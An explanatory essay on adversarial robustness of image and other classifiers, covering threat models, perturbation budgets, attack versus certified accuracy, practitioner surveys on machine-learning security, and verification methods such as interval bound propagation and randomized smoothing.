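# Machine-learning robustness: from theoretical guarantees to tools security staff can use

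## What a robustness claim says

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the subject to a 1988 paper and to work in 2004 on getting messages past spam filters. It grew into a large field after 2013, when two groups independently showed how to fool models, including neural networks, by using a model's gradients to calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards an error fastest.

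Much of this research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one category from a fixed list. For example, a classifier might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph as a cat, a lorry or a frog. Typically the model computes a score for each category and returns the category with the highest score. An attacker can therefore cause an error by changing the input slightly until a wrong category scores highest, without breaking anything in the software.

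An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed so that a model gives a wrong answer. Researchers do not quite agree on the definition. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, prefers one that requires neither a small change nor an original input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that some papers also count any change of answer as a successful attack, even if the first answer was wrong.

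In an evasion attack, the attacker makes such changes to the inputs of a trained model, whereas in a poisoning attack the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters. An evasion attack can be carried out without a computer. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a sign classifier misclassified the signs.

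### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could show the defence to be wrong. The attacker's aim can be narrow. In malware detection, for example, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not about an attacker who gets a harmless program blocked.

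An attacker's knowledge is usually described as white-box or black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and any defence around it. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. Even with black-box access, recent attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers ordinarily do. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand an ignorant one, but not necessarily the other way round.

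That leaves what the attacker can change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the threat model allows, and it has no meaning without a distance to measure it by. Write δ for the change, a list with one number for each value in the input. Two distances dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

The first, ℓ∞ ("l-infinity"), is the largest change to any single value. On images whose brightness runs in 255 steps, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the picture by up to eight steps. The second, ℓ2, is straight-line distance, which limits the total change. An ℓ2 budget of 108/255 lets the attacker change one colour value by 108 steps if all the others stay the same.

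Each budget therefore allows some attacks that the other rules out. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. Shifting all of them by eight steps, as the ℓ∞ budget permits, produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, roughly four times the ℓ2 budget of 108/255 (0.42).

Researchers like these distances because they make the question precise, but attackers don't have to stay within them. Carlini and colleagues call such threat models highly limited, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails against small measured changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Real attacks can look very different. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without any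 optimisation.

### Attacks and certificates

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) borrow the distinction between testing and verification from engineering. Testing means trying the system under several conditions and watching what it does, while verification means producing an argument that it will not misbehave under a whole range of conditions. Robustness research has a version of each.

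One way to test a robustness claim is to attack the model. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust at that input, and anyone can run the adversarial example to check. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes that a failed attack at radius ε does not guarantee that the model is safe at that radius, since a better search might have succeeded. Random trials provide even weaker evidence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have slightly under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it directly. They describe robustness as a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack exists, and nobody can try every attack.

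The verification version is a certificate, which is a proof that the model's answer stays the same for every change to one input within a stated distance. Researchers obtain it by calculating limits on the model's output, or from the model's answers to many noisy copies of the input. It holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within that distance. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate does not show whether the answer is correct. Their example is a classifier that returns the same category for every input, which can be certified everywhere but is useless.

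For that reason, researchers report certified accuracy, which counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly and a certificate exists at the stated budget. Measuring it requires a test set with known correct answers.

### Three accuracies on one test set

In an invented example, an engineer has 1,000 labelled test images and a fixed budget ε. The model classifies 900 of them correctly. The engineer runs a set of attacks on those 900, and the model still classifies 640 correctly. Separately, a verifier (software that tries to prove or refute a stated property of a given network) certifies 410.

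| Test images (invented figures) | Number | Status at budget ε |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 100 | Not robust |
| Right at first, wrong after an attack | 260 | Not robust, with an adversarial example to show for each |
| Right after every attack tried, no certificate | 230 | Unknown |
| Right, with a certificate | 410 | Robust |

The accuracy under attack is 64% and the certified accuracy is 41%. What one would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of test images that no allowed change can turn into an error. It lies somewhere between the two figures, and the reasoning goes image by image. If an image has a certificate and the right answer, no allowed change can cause an error, so it belongs to the truly robust ones. If an image is truly robust, it survives every attack, including those the engineer happened to run. And an image that survives was right to begin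 with, since changing nothing is also an allowed change. Averaged over the test set, this gives

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \text{clean accuracy},$$

where clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model gets right, here 90%. With a certificate and no attacks at all, the engineer could only have placed the truth between 41% and 90%. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) describes attacks in just this role, as a way to bring down the upper bound.

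The 23 points in the middle represent 230 specific images for which the engineer has neither a proof of robustness nor a counterexample. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls this share the certification gap. A stronger attack may find counterexamples for some of these images and a sharper verifier may certify others, but the figures don't show which is more likely. All 230 could be robust, or none, so the midpoint, 52.5%, is not an estimate of robust accuracy.

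Published results can look much like this. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) built image classifiers whose design limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. They tested one on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with an ℓ2 budget of 108/255. Its accuracy was 81.1% on clean images and 62.6% under AutoAttack, a widely used fixed set of attacks. Its certified accuracy was 40.4%, which leaves 22.2 points unsettled. At a third of that budget, accuracy under AutoAttack was 76.1% and certified accuracy was 69.9%, leaving about six points unsettled.

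A narrow gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy does not mean that a model is accurate. Lai and colleagues also quote results for a CIFAR-10 model trained to make proofs easy. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 35.4% under attack and its certified accuracy was 35.3%, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. But its clean accuracy was 48.9%, so it misclassified more than half of the images even without an attack.

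### When the figures do not belong together

The ordering above is guaranteed only when every figure comes from the same model and test images, with the same distance and budget. Under those conditions, if accuracy under attack falls below certified accuracy, there is a mistake in the proof or the code. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack partly to check for such mistakes.

Certified accuracy can exceed accuracy under attack, without either figure being wrong, when the two figures are for different attack budgets. A larger model from the same paper had a certified accuracy of 42.5% with an ℓ2 budget of 108/255, but an accuracy of 21.0% under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The two results are consistent because the ℓ∞ attacker may make changes about four times as large, in ℓ2 norm, as any the certificate covers. A reader who saw the percentages without their budgets would conclude that the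 proof was false.

The opposite error is harder to spot because the figures come out in the expected order. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares attacks under an ℓ∞ budget with certificates whose ℓ2 radius is the same number. It also reports attack survivors as a percentage of the inputs the model classified correctly at first, but certified inputs as a percentage of all inputs. The paper acknowledges both points and concludes that the ordering does not validate its certificates. In the invented example, where 41% of inputs are certified, the change of denominator alone would widen the gap from 23 points to 30, because the 640 survivors are 64% of all inputs but 71% of the 900 classified correctly.

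The names of these measures also vary. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) abbreviates certified accuracy to VRA and accuracy under attack to ERA. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses "certified test set accuracy" for true robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which the answer is actually correct and stable, and "approximate certified accuracy" for the share on which its procedure returned a certificate. The paper separates the two because randomized smoothing derives certificates from a finite number of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The lower bound on true robust accuracy therefore holds only with high probability. The effect is usually small, since at a failure rate of one in a thousand per image, one would expect at most one false certificate among 1,000 images.

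### From the test set to an incoming image

A certificate is less informative in service than in testing, because images in service don't come with the right answers. Suppose a system computes a certificate at radius ε for an arriving image. If the sender changed the original image by no more than ε, the original lies within the certified distance, so the change cannot have altered the model's answer. That answer may still be wrong, if the model would have misread the original too. But nothing in the arriving image shows that the sender kept to ε. A larger change can move the input well inside the region of a wrong category, where the model's wrong answer is stable and can also be certified. Cullen and colleagues mainly argue that because clean and attacked inputs can both be certified, a certificate alone cannot distinguish them. They suggest that today's guarantees may offer more "security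 theater" than security.

That seems fair as a warning about single certificates but too strong as a verdict on certified accuracy. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* argues that certified accuracy on the original distribution of inputs is a floor on expected accuracy against any attacker who stays within the budget, however that attacker chooses the changes. The 41% in the example describes an average, and it applies only to inputs like those in the test set and attackers who stay inside ε.

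### Three people and their questions

Suppose a company is about to deploy such a classifier. A researcher who works on proofs asks for how many of the 1,000 images, and out to what distance, one can prove that the answer will not change. The researcher's goal is to raise the 41%. The engineer who trains the model asks whether this version is better than the last one and how much ordinary accuracy was lost in improving it. Methods that raise robustness tend to lower accuracy, so the engineer tracks all the percentages.

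The security analyst who has to approve the release is not a machine-learning specialist. The analyst needs to know whether a motivated attacker could get past the system, how much effort that would take, and what damage would follow. Experience with other security tools may mislead the analyst. As Vassilev and colleagues note, modern cryptography often relies on algorithms that are proven secure under stated conditions, but the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no equivalent proofs.

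The researcher's proof covers one model, one input and one measured distance, but the analyst has to protect a running system from attackers who choose their own methods. To apply research results to that system, someone has to judge whether those methods fall within ε, and whether 64% reflects a robust model or a weak attack. Both judgements require specialist knowledge that the analyst does not have.

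## What security staff are asked to decide, and what they know

Suppose an online marketplace plans to use the classifier that scored 64% under attack to catch banned goods in the photos sellers upload. A security analyst has to approve the classifier before it goes live.

The analyst must first decide which attacks matter. A dishonest seller wants a banned item to pass as a permitted one, so evasion is the obvious concern. If the marketplace retrains the classifier on sellers' uploads, the seller could also poison it. A competitor with an account might try to copy the model by querying it. Testing for all three attacks takes time and different skills.

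A test for evasion needs a distance measure and a budget, which is the largest change the test allows. Researchers often use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for small images, but a seller can also crop the photograph, or put a sticker on the item and photograph it again. The analyst has to judge whether a test at 8/255 is relevant to such a seller and, if it isn't, what to test instead.

Someone also has to choose the software and its settings. The user of an attack library, which packages many published attacks behind a common interface, must choose which attacks to run and how long each one searches. A careless choice can make the model look more robust than it is.

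When the result is 64%, the analyst has to decide whether that is good enough. The percentage is an average over test images, but sellers choose what they upload, and a seller with ten photographs of the same item needs only one to get through. The analyst also has to decide whether to test again each time engineers retrain the model, somebody changes how the site resizes photographs, or researchers publish a stronger attack.

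### How ordinary software security spreads its expertise

Analysts face similar decisions about ordinary software, but there they can use tools and databases that other people maintain. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, then went through the usual steps of secure software development to see which ones had no equivalent for machine learning.

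When a researcher finds a flaw in a software product, the flaw receives an identifier in a public database, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a severity score out of 10. For example, a flaw in Internet Explorer that let attackers run their own code became CVE-2020-0674, with a base score of 7.5. An analyst can then scan the company's machines for the affected version and, usually, fix the flaw by installing the vendor's patch. The analyst does not need to understand the programming error behind the flaw.

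Analysts also share a searchable catalogue of attack techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, which lists who uses each technique and how to detect it. They write detection rules in common formats such as Sigma so that other companies can use them. Static-analysis tools search source code for known kinds of mistake without running the code, and developers build security checks into the automated steps that put new code into production.

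There is some evidence that such routines help. Kumar and colleagues report that after Microsoft adopted its secure development process, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of its database software. These are Microsoft's figures about its own products, and they count only reported flaws.

The authors found little of this for machine learning in 2020. They called for a catalogue of attacks and a way to number and score vulnerabilities. Attack libraries already existed, but researchers had hardly explored static analysis for adversarial weaknesses.

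Some of these gaps exist because the field is young, but one difference is harder to remove. A CVE entry describes a flaw in a product that many companies run in the same version, so one person's discovery helps all of them. The marketplace trained its own classifier, which no other company runs, so no database lists its weaknesses and no vendor will send a patch if the test goes badly. The company's engineers have to retrain the model or add other checks around it, and then somebody has to repeat the test.

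### What people assume about attacks

Kumar and colleagues interviewed a developer who built models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations, though at some one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were in cybersecurity. All 28 said the security of their AI systems was important, but only five said they had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it.

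Many of the security analysts assumed that TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, the common frameworks for building models, were already hardened against adversarial attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the analysts were reasoning from ordinary software, where they would expect Google or Facebook to test a library thoroughly before releasing it. The analysts may be right about the code, but adversarial examples exploit what a model has learned from its data, so even a bug-free framework does not prevent them. The paper doesn't report how many analysts made this mistake, so we can't tell how common it was.

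Some of the paper's counts are also inconsistent, though not by enough to change the general picture. In its introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models, but in its findings the figure is 22 of 25, leaving out three government organisations that gave no satisfactory answer. Each respondent could name only one attack as the most damaging, yet the answers add up to 29. Ten chose poisoning, six chose theft of the model and only two chose adversarial examples, so most of these organisations were worried about attacks other than the one that robustness certificates address. The authors think poisoning may have stood out because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive after Twitter users sent it abusive messages.

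People who build models can also confuse attacks on models with ordinary security threats. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups, most of whom had studied machine learning, and asked them to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might strike. Participants often confused the two kinds of threat. One began by discussing evasion and ended up talking about access keys. Another took "backdoor", which in this field means a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model, to mean a malicious Python module.

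The confusion matters because an evasion attack doesn't require stolen keys or a break-in. For *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. One participant's company let outsiders query its models through an exposed interface. The participant didn't consider adversarial examples much of a problem, believing that only someone who had got deep inside the company's back end could create them. Anyone with access to the interface could probably have done so.

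Bieringer and colleagues also noticed that practitioners and researchers mean different things by a system. Research papers usually test one model. Of the 15 participants, 11 described their project as a sequence of steps, and six described several pipelines or several uses of machine learning within one pipeline. In one participant's project, each model worked on the output of the one before. A robustness score for a single model covers only part of such a system, and someone in the company has to work out what it implies for the rest.

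### Who is responsible for testing the model

Mink and colleagues hired their participants through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and did not mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning. Only one had tested a model for adversarial attacks before release, and none monitored a running model for them.

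Several participants thought the job belonged to someone else, such as the security team, the IT department or the web developers. The security team was often distant from them. One data scientist in banking had never worked on a project with it, but was not very concerned because they counted on it as the first line of defence. Four of the 15 people in Bieringer and colleagues' study also passed responsibility for attacks on models to others, such as another team or the client.

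The security analysts whom Kumar and colleagues interviewed also relied on others, in their case the makers of the frameworks. Ten of the 28 organisations bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. These studies questioned different people at different companies, so they don't document a single firm in which everyone relies on someone else. But within one firm, the data scientist could rely on the security team while the security team relies on the framework, so that nobody tests the model.

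Even people who wanted to protect their models had trouble finding something to use. None of the 21 participants in Mink and colleagues' study knew of a ready-made defence they could install. Many said they would look for a Python package or a function on the cloud platform they already used. Participants found research papers hard to read and their results hard to reproduce. One participant who worked on defence intelligence thought proper protection would take three or four very expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. Another said a bank would not accept a loss of accuracy, because it would cost the bank money.

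Many participants wanted popular frameworks to include defences, which would save them a great deal of work. The analysts in Kumar and colleagues' study wrongly believed that the frameworks already included them. If frameworks did add defences, security staff would still need to find out which attacks those defences stop.

### How common the knowledge is

A set of 15 or 21 interviews can show how people misunderstand a subject, but it is too small to show how common the misunderstandings are. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) uses questionnaires from 139 practitioners, of whom 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of adversarial machine learning. Only 17.3% reported knowledge of all three.

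The true shares among practitioners are probably lower. The authors recruited through their own contacts and online communities, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an attack library. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had not come across the topic or did not think it relevant to their area. The respondents also rated their own knowledge. Most were machine-learning engineers, researchers or data scientists, so the survey provides little information about the security analyst who has to approve a model.

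Few respondents could have learned about these attacks at work. Twenty-four of the 139 had seen someone circumvent one of their AI systems, but when Grosse and colleagues asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of the five described evasion, and respondents doubted that two of these cases were deliberate. Some replies were too vague to classify, so five may be an undercount. About half the respondents rated an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as unlikely or very unlikely.

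In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and concluded that concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. If this held generally, security staff would be more likely than a model's builders to ask for a robustness test, even though they would be less able to run one.

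Twelve people are too few to establish that security background made a difference and machine-learning background did not. Kakkad and colleagues report six significance tests. The two for security background gave p-values (the probability of a pattern at least this strong if background made no difference) of 0.017 and 0.035, which they count as correlations. The two for machine learning gave 0.101 and 0.056, which they count as no correlation. But 0.035 and 0.056 differ little, even though they fall on either side of the conventional 0.05 threshold. A common correction for running six tests lowers the threshold to 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and neither security result meets it. Ten of the 12 participants had also worked in machine learning, leaving only two without that experience for comparison. Some participants came from a conference for women in cybersecurity and others from a message board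 for the alumni of one university.

In Grosse and colleagues' larger sample, the 15 respondents from IT security companies rated evasion as more relevant to them than the other respondents did, which supports half of the conclusion. The other half is more doubtful, because people who reported more knowledge of machine learning were also more concerned about some of the attacks. Knowledge of adversarial machine learning was more clearly linked to concern. This link seems plausible, although people may also have read about these attacks because they were already worried.

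This evidence is also getting old. Four of the five studies appeared between 2020 and 2023, and Kakkad and colleagues recruited partly at a 2023 conference. Bieringer and colleagues date their interviews to 2019 but say that the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to work remotely, so the year is probably wrong. Most of the answers therefore predate the wide use of language models at work. Security teams have since had to deal with chatbots and coding assistants, and may well know more about attacks on AI than the people in these studies did, but it is unclear whether they know more about testing a classifier.

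### The 37% figure

More recent surveys are larger, but they ask about procedures rather than knowledge. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026), cites a figure that only 37% of organisations have a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deployment. It uses this figure to argue that companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to secure it.

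The figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), which surveyed 321 qualified respondents in September and October 2024. The figure was already out of date when the agenda appeared. *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), published that January, puts the share at 64%, made up of 40% of organisations that review their AI tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. About a third still have no process.

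A rise this large probably reflects a real change, but the size of that change is uncertain. The World Economic Forum reports that the later survey had 804 qualified respondents, including 316 chief information security officers and 105 chief executives. That sample was two and a half times as large as the earlier one, so some of the difference may come from who answered. Senior executives are also more likely to know that a process exists than to know what it checks.

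Neither percentage measures robustness testing. The question covers AI tools in general, which would include products a company buys. A company that asks every chatbot supplier where it stores customer data could truthfully answer yes without ever testing a model against attacks. The 64% is best read as an upper limit on the share of organisations that test robustness before deployment, and the true share could be far lower.

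### A shared resource for practitioners

Gekker and colleagues propose a remedy, an AI security resource hub, that resembles the shared databases of ordinary software security. The hub would be an open collection of tools, guidance and training material that a small team of curators would keep up to date. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, 14 of whom attended a workshop to score proposals. The hub came first for cost-effectiveness, a score that weighs a proposal's importance against the effort involved and the work that others are already doing. It did not make the top ten on importance alone, so the experts apparently saw it as an improvement that would take little effort and not as one of the field's most pressing needs.

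Each entry would include a short note on what the tool is and isn't good for, the date of the last review, and a warning if the tool is no longer maintained. Developers without security training would get a separate starting page with basic checks. The hub would link to existing databases such as MITRE ATLAS, the kind of catalogue of attacks on AI systems that Kumar and colleagues asked for in 2020.

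Several of the agenda's authors work for companies that sell AI security services. The paper's disclosure lists recommendations that could bring those companies business, including red-team specifications and auditing protocols but not the hub. A bigger concern for the marketplace's analyst is that the hub might not cover the right subject, since the agenda deals mainly with the most capable general-purpose models and describes attacks on classifiers as the field's early work.

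If the hub did cover classifiers, it could help the analyst avoid an abandoned tool or one built for a different kind of model. The analyst would still need to find out what sellers are likely to do to their photographs and how many banned items the marketplace can tolerate, and may be better placed to do so than a machine-learning researcher, since the answers depend on the business and its customers. But a specialist would have to turn those answers into a distance, a budget and a set of attacks, and no public resource could provide a result for a model that only the marketplace has.

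## Why guarantees are proved for one model at a time

A certificate is calculated using one network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a verifier needs a classifier, an input and a radius. The radius depends on the distance used, such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2. Changing any of these four changes the problem the verifier has to solve.

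Researchers do the calculation in three main ways. Bound propagation computes limits on the output from limits on the input. Randomized smoothing derives a certificate from the network's outputs for many noisy copies of the input. Lipschitz methods rely on a known limit on how fast the network's output can change. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses the same three groups and reports that smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results for ℓ2. Researchers mostly use bound propagation for ℓ∞.

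### Following a range through the network

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, then usually applies a simple function to the sum. ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, every input value can lie anywhere within ε of where it started. Bound propagation takes those ranges and computes a range for each unit in the next layer, then for the layer after that, until it reaches the output. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand:

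$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad m=h_1+h_2-1$$

Here m is the margin, the score of the correct category minus the score of its rival. The answer is right as long as m is above zero. At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, so the margin is also 1.

Suppose the budget is 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Each hidden unit must lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so the margin is at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Because the margin stays above zero, these few additions certify the input against all of the infinitely many changes within the budget.

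The true minimum is higher, at 0.8. While both sums are positive, ReLU leaves them unchanged, so the x₂ terms cancel and h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁. The worst the attacker can do is lower x₁ to 0.9. The interval calculation gave a lower figure because it handled each hidden unit separately. The unit h₁ is lowest when x₂ is −0.1 and h₂ is lowest when x₂ is +0.1, but no single input has both values.

At a budget of 0.3, the same slack makes the proof fail. Each hidden unit lies between 0.4 and 1.6, which gives a bound of 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. The true minimum is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, so no allowed change can cause an error, but the bound is too loose to prove it. An engineer would have to count this input as unknown, like the 230 images in the earlier example. For any budget ε up to 0.5, the interval bound is 1 − 4ε and the true minimum is 1 − 2ε. The proof therefore stops working at a budget of 0.25,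 half the budget at which the network actually fails.

Real networks use the same arithmetic on a larger scale. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each range as a midpoint μ and a half-width r. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the new values are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

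where |W| contains the weights with their minus signs removed. For a ReLU, one applies the function to both ends of the range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice. But with the minus signs gone, half-widths can only add up and never cancel, so the slack tends to grow with every layer.

### Tighter bounds and exact search

One remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. Methods such as CROWN do this by bounding each unit with a linear expression in the inputs. In the small network at budget 0.3, both hidden units stay positive, so the margin is 2x₁ − 1. Its minimum is exactly 0.4, so the proof that failed with intervals now succeeds.

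The difficulty comes from units whose sum could be either positive or negative, because ReLU bends at zero and no single straight line matches it on both sides. The method encloses the bend between straight lines. For example, if a unit's sum z can be anywhere from −1 to 1, its output never exceeds (z + 1)/2. At z = 0, that line allows an output of 0.5, although the real output is 0. Each uncertain unit adds some of this slack, and a deep network can have thousands of such units.

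An exact method removes the slack by treating the two cases separately. Either the unit is active and passes on its sum, or it is inactive and outputs zero. Once every uncertain unit is assigned a case, the network is linear and standard software can settle the question. But n such units can have 2ⁿ combinations of cases. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives this as one reason straightforward exact search fails on large networks.

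Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them. Their algorithm delays splitting units into cases for as long as it can. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. Trying every combination would have meant up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, but the algorithm proved several properties of these networks because it could ignore many of the units. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a given network may be much easier.

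Current verifiers combine the two approaches. They start with bounds that are quick to compute and split units into cases only where those bounds are inconclusive. Even so, difficult properties often can't be verified with a reasonable amount of computation, according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*).

In practice the engineer sets a time limit. Gowal and colleagues allowed ten minutes per image, then tried a less compute-intensive approximate method, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. A certified accuracy obtained this way can be too low but not too high, and a faster computer or a better verifier might raise it without changing the model.

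When exact search does finish, it can find errors that an attack misses. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after a strong gradient-based attack, which took 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. Under the same limit on changes to the image, exact search found a version that the network classified as a 2.

### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

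Interval bounds are usually too loose to certify a network trained in the ordinary way. Gowal and colleagues therefore used the bounds during training. At each step they computed the worst scores the intervals allowed and adjusted the weights to improve both those and the ordinary scores. They started with a budget of zero and raised it gradually. The bounds on the resulting networks were much tighter. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, certified accuracy was 32.0%, compared with 21.8% for the best earlier method.

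Scaling this up was hard. The same researchers trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, after shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy was 6.1% with a budget of only 1/255. That is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but too low to be useful to a business.

Interval bounds are still the basis of the best training methods of this type, and progress has been slower than the literature suggests. In 2025, Lai and colleagues quoted a CIFAR-10 model with 35.3% certified accuracy at 8/255, only about three points better than the 2018 result. Kaulen and colleagues point out that researchers usually tune a new method by hand to one compromise between clean and certified accuracy, then compare it with rivals tuned to a different one. They ran an automated search over the whole range of compromises for each method. Many older methods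 did better than in their published results, and the advances of recent years looked smaller, especially at larger budgets. No method was best throughout, but SABR generally did better where clean accuracy mattered most, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy did.

Kaulen and colleagues also note that networks trained for certification generally do far worse on clean data than ordinary ones. Bound propagation would therefore probably not certify the marketplace's existing classifier. The engineers would have to train a new one, accept more mistakes on honest sellers' photographs, and then run the verifier on the replacement.

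### Classifying noisy copies

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to each, classifies the noisy copies with the base model, and returns the most common answer. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, sets its strength. The base model and the vote together form a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to this classifier, not to the base model alone.

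Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* contains a proof that the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives about 2.33 for a probability of 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. Within an ℓ2 radius of 1, an attacker can change 1,000 pixels by eight brightness steps each.

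The proof bounds how quickly an attacker could change the vote. If the attacker shifts the image by some distance, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Among all the base models that give the winner 99% of the vote at the original image, there is a worst one, for which the winner's share falls fastest. In the example, that worst-case share is about 91% after a shift of 0.5, 63% after 1.0, and 50% after 1.16. The formula can't be improved without more information about the model in use, because that model might be the worst one.

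Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate rests on an estimate. The standard procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winner, then 100,000 new ones to calculate a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence. It takes p_B to be whatever is left over. This puts a ceiling on the radius even if all 100,000 copies agree. With a permitted failure probability α of 0.001 and n samples, the most one can claim after a unanimous vote is

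$$p_A \ge \alpha^{1/n} = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993,$$

which gives a radius of about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. The true radius might be far larger, but the sample can't show it. Ten times as many copies, all unanimous, would raise the ceiling only to about 2.2.

Stronger noise raises the maximum radius that can be certified but makes the images harder to recognise. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 had an accuracy of 67% without an attack and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3.0, but accuracy without an attack fell to 44%.

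The great advantage of smoothing is that the proof assumes nothing about the base model, which can be of any size and design. Researchers need only its answers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that combine images and text. In practice, engineers usually train the base model on noisy pictures, because if it can't recognise them, the vote will be close and the certificate small or missing.

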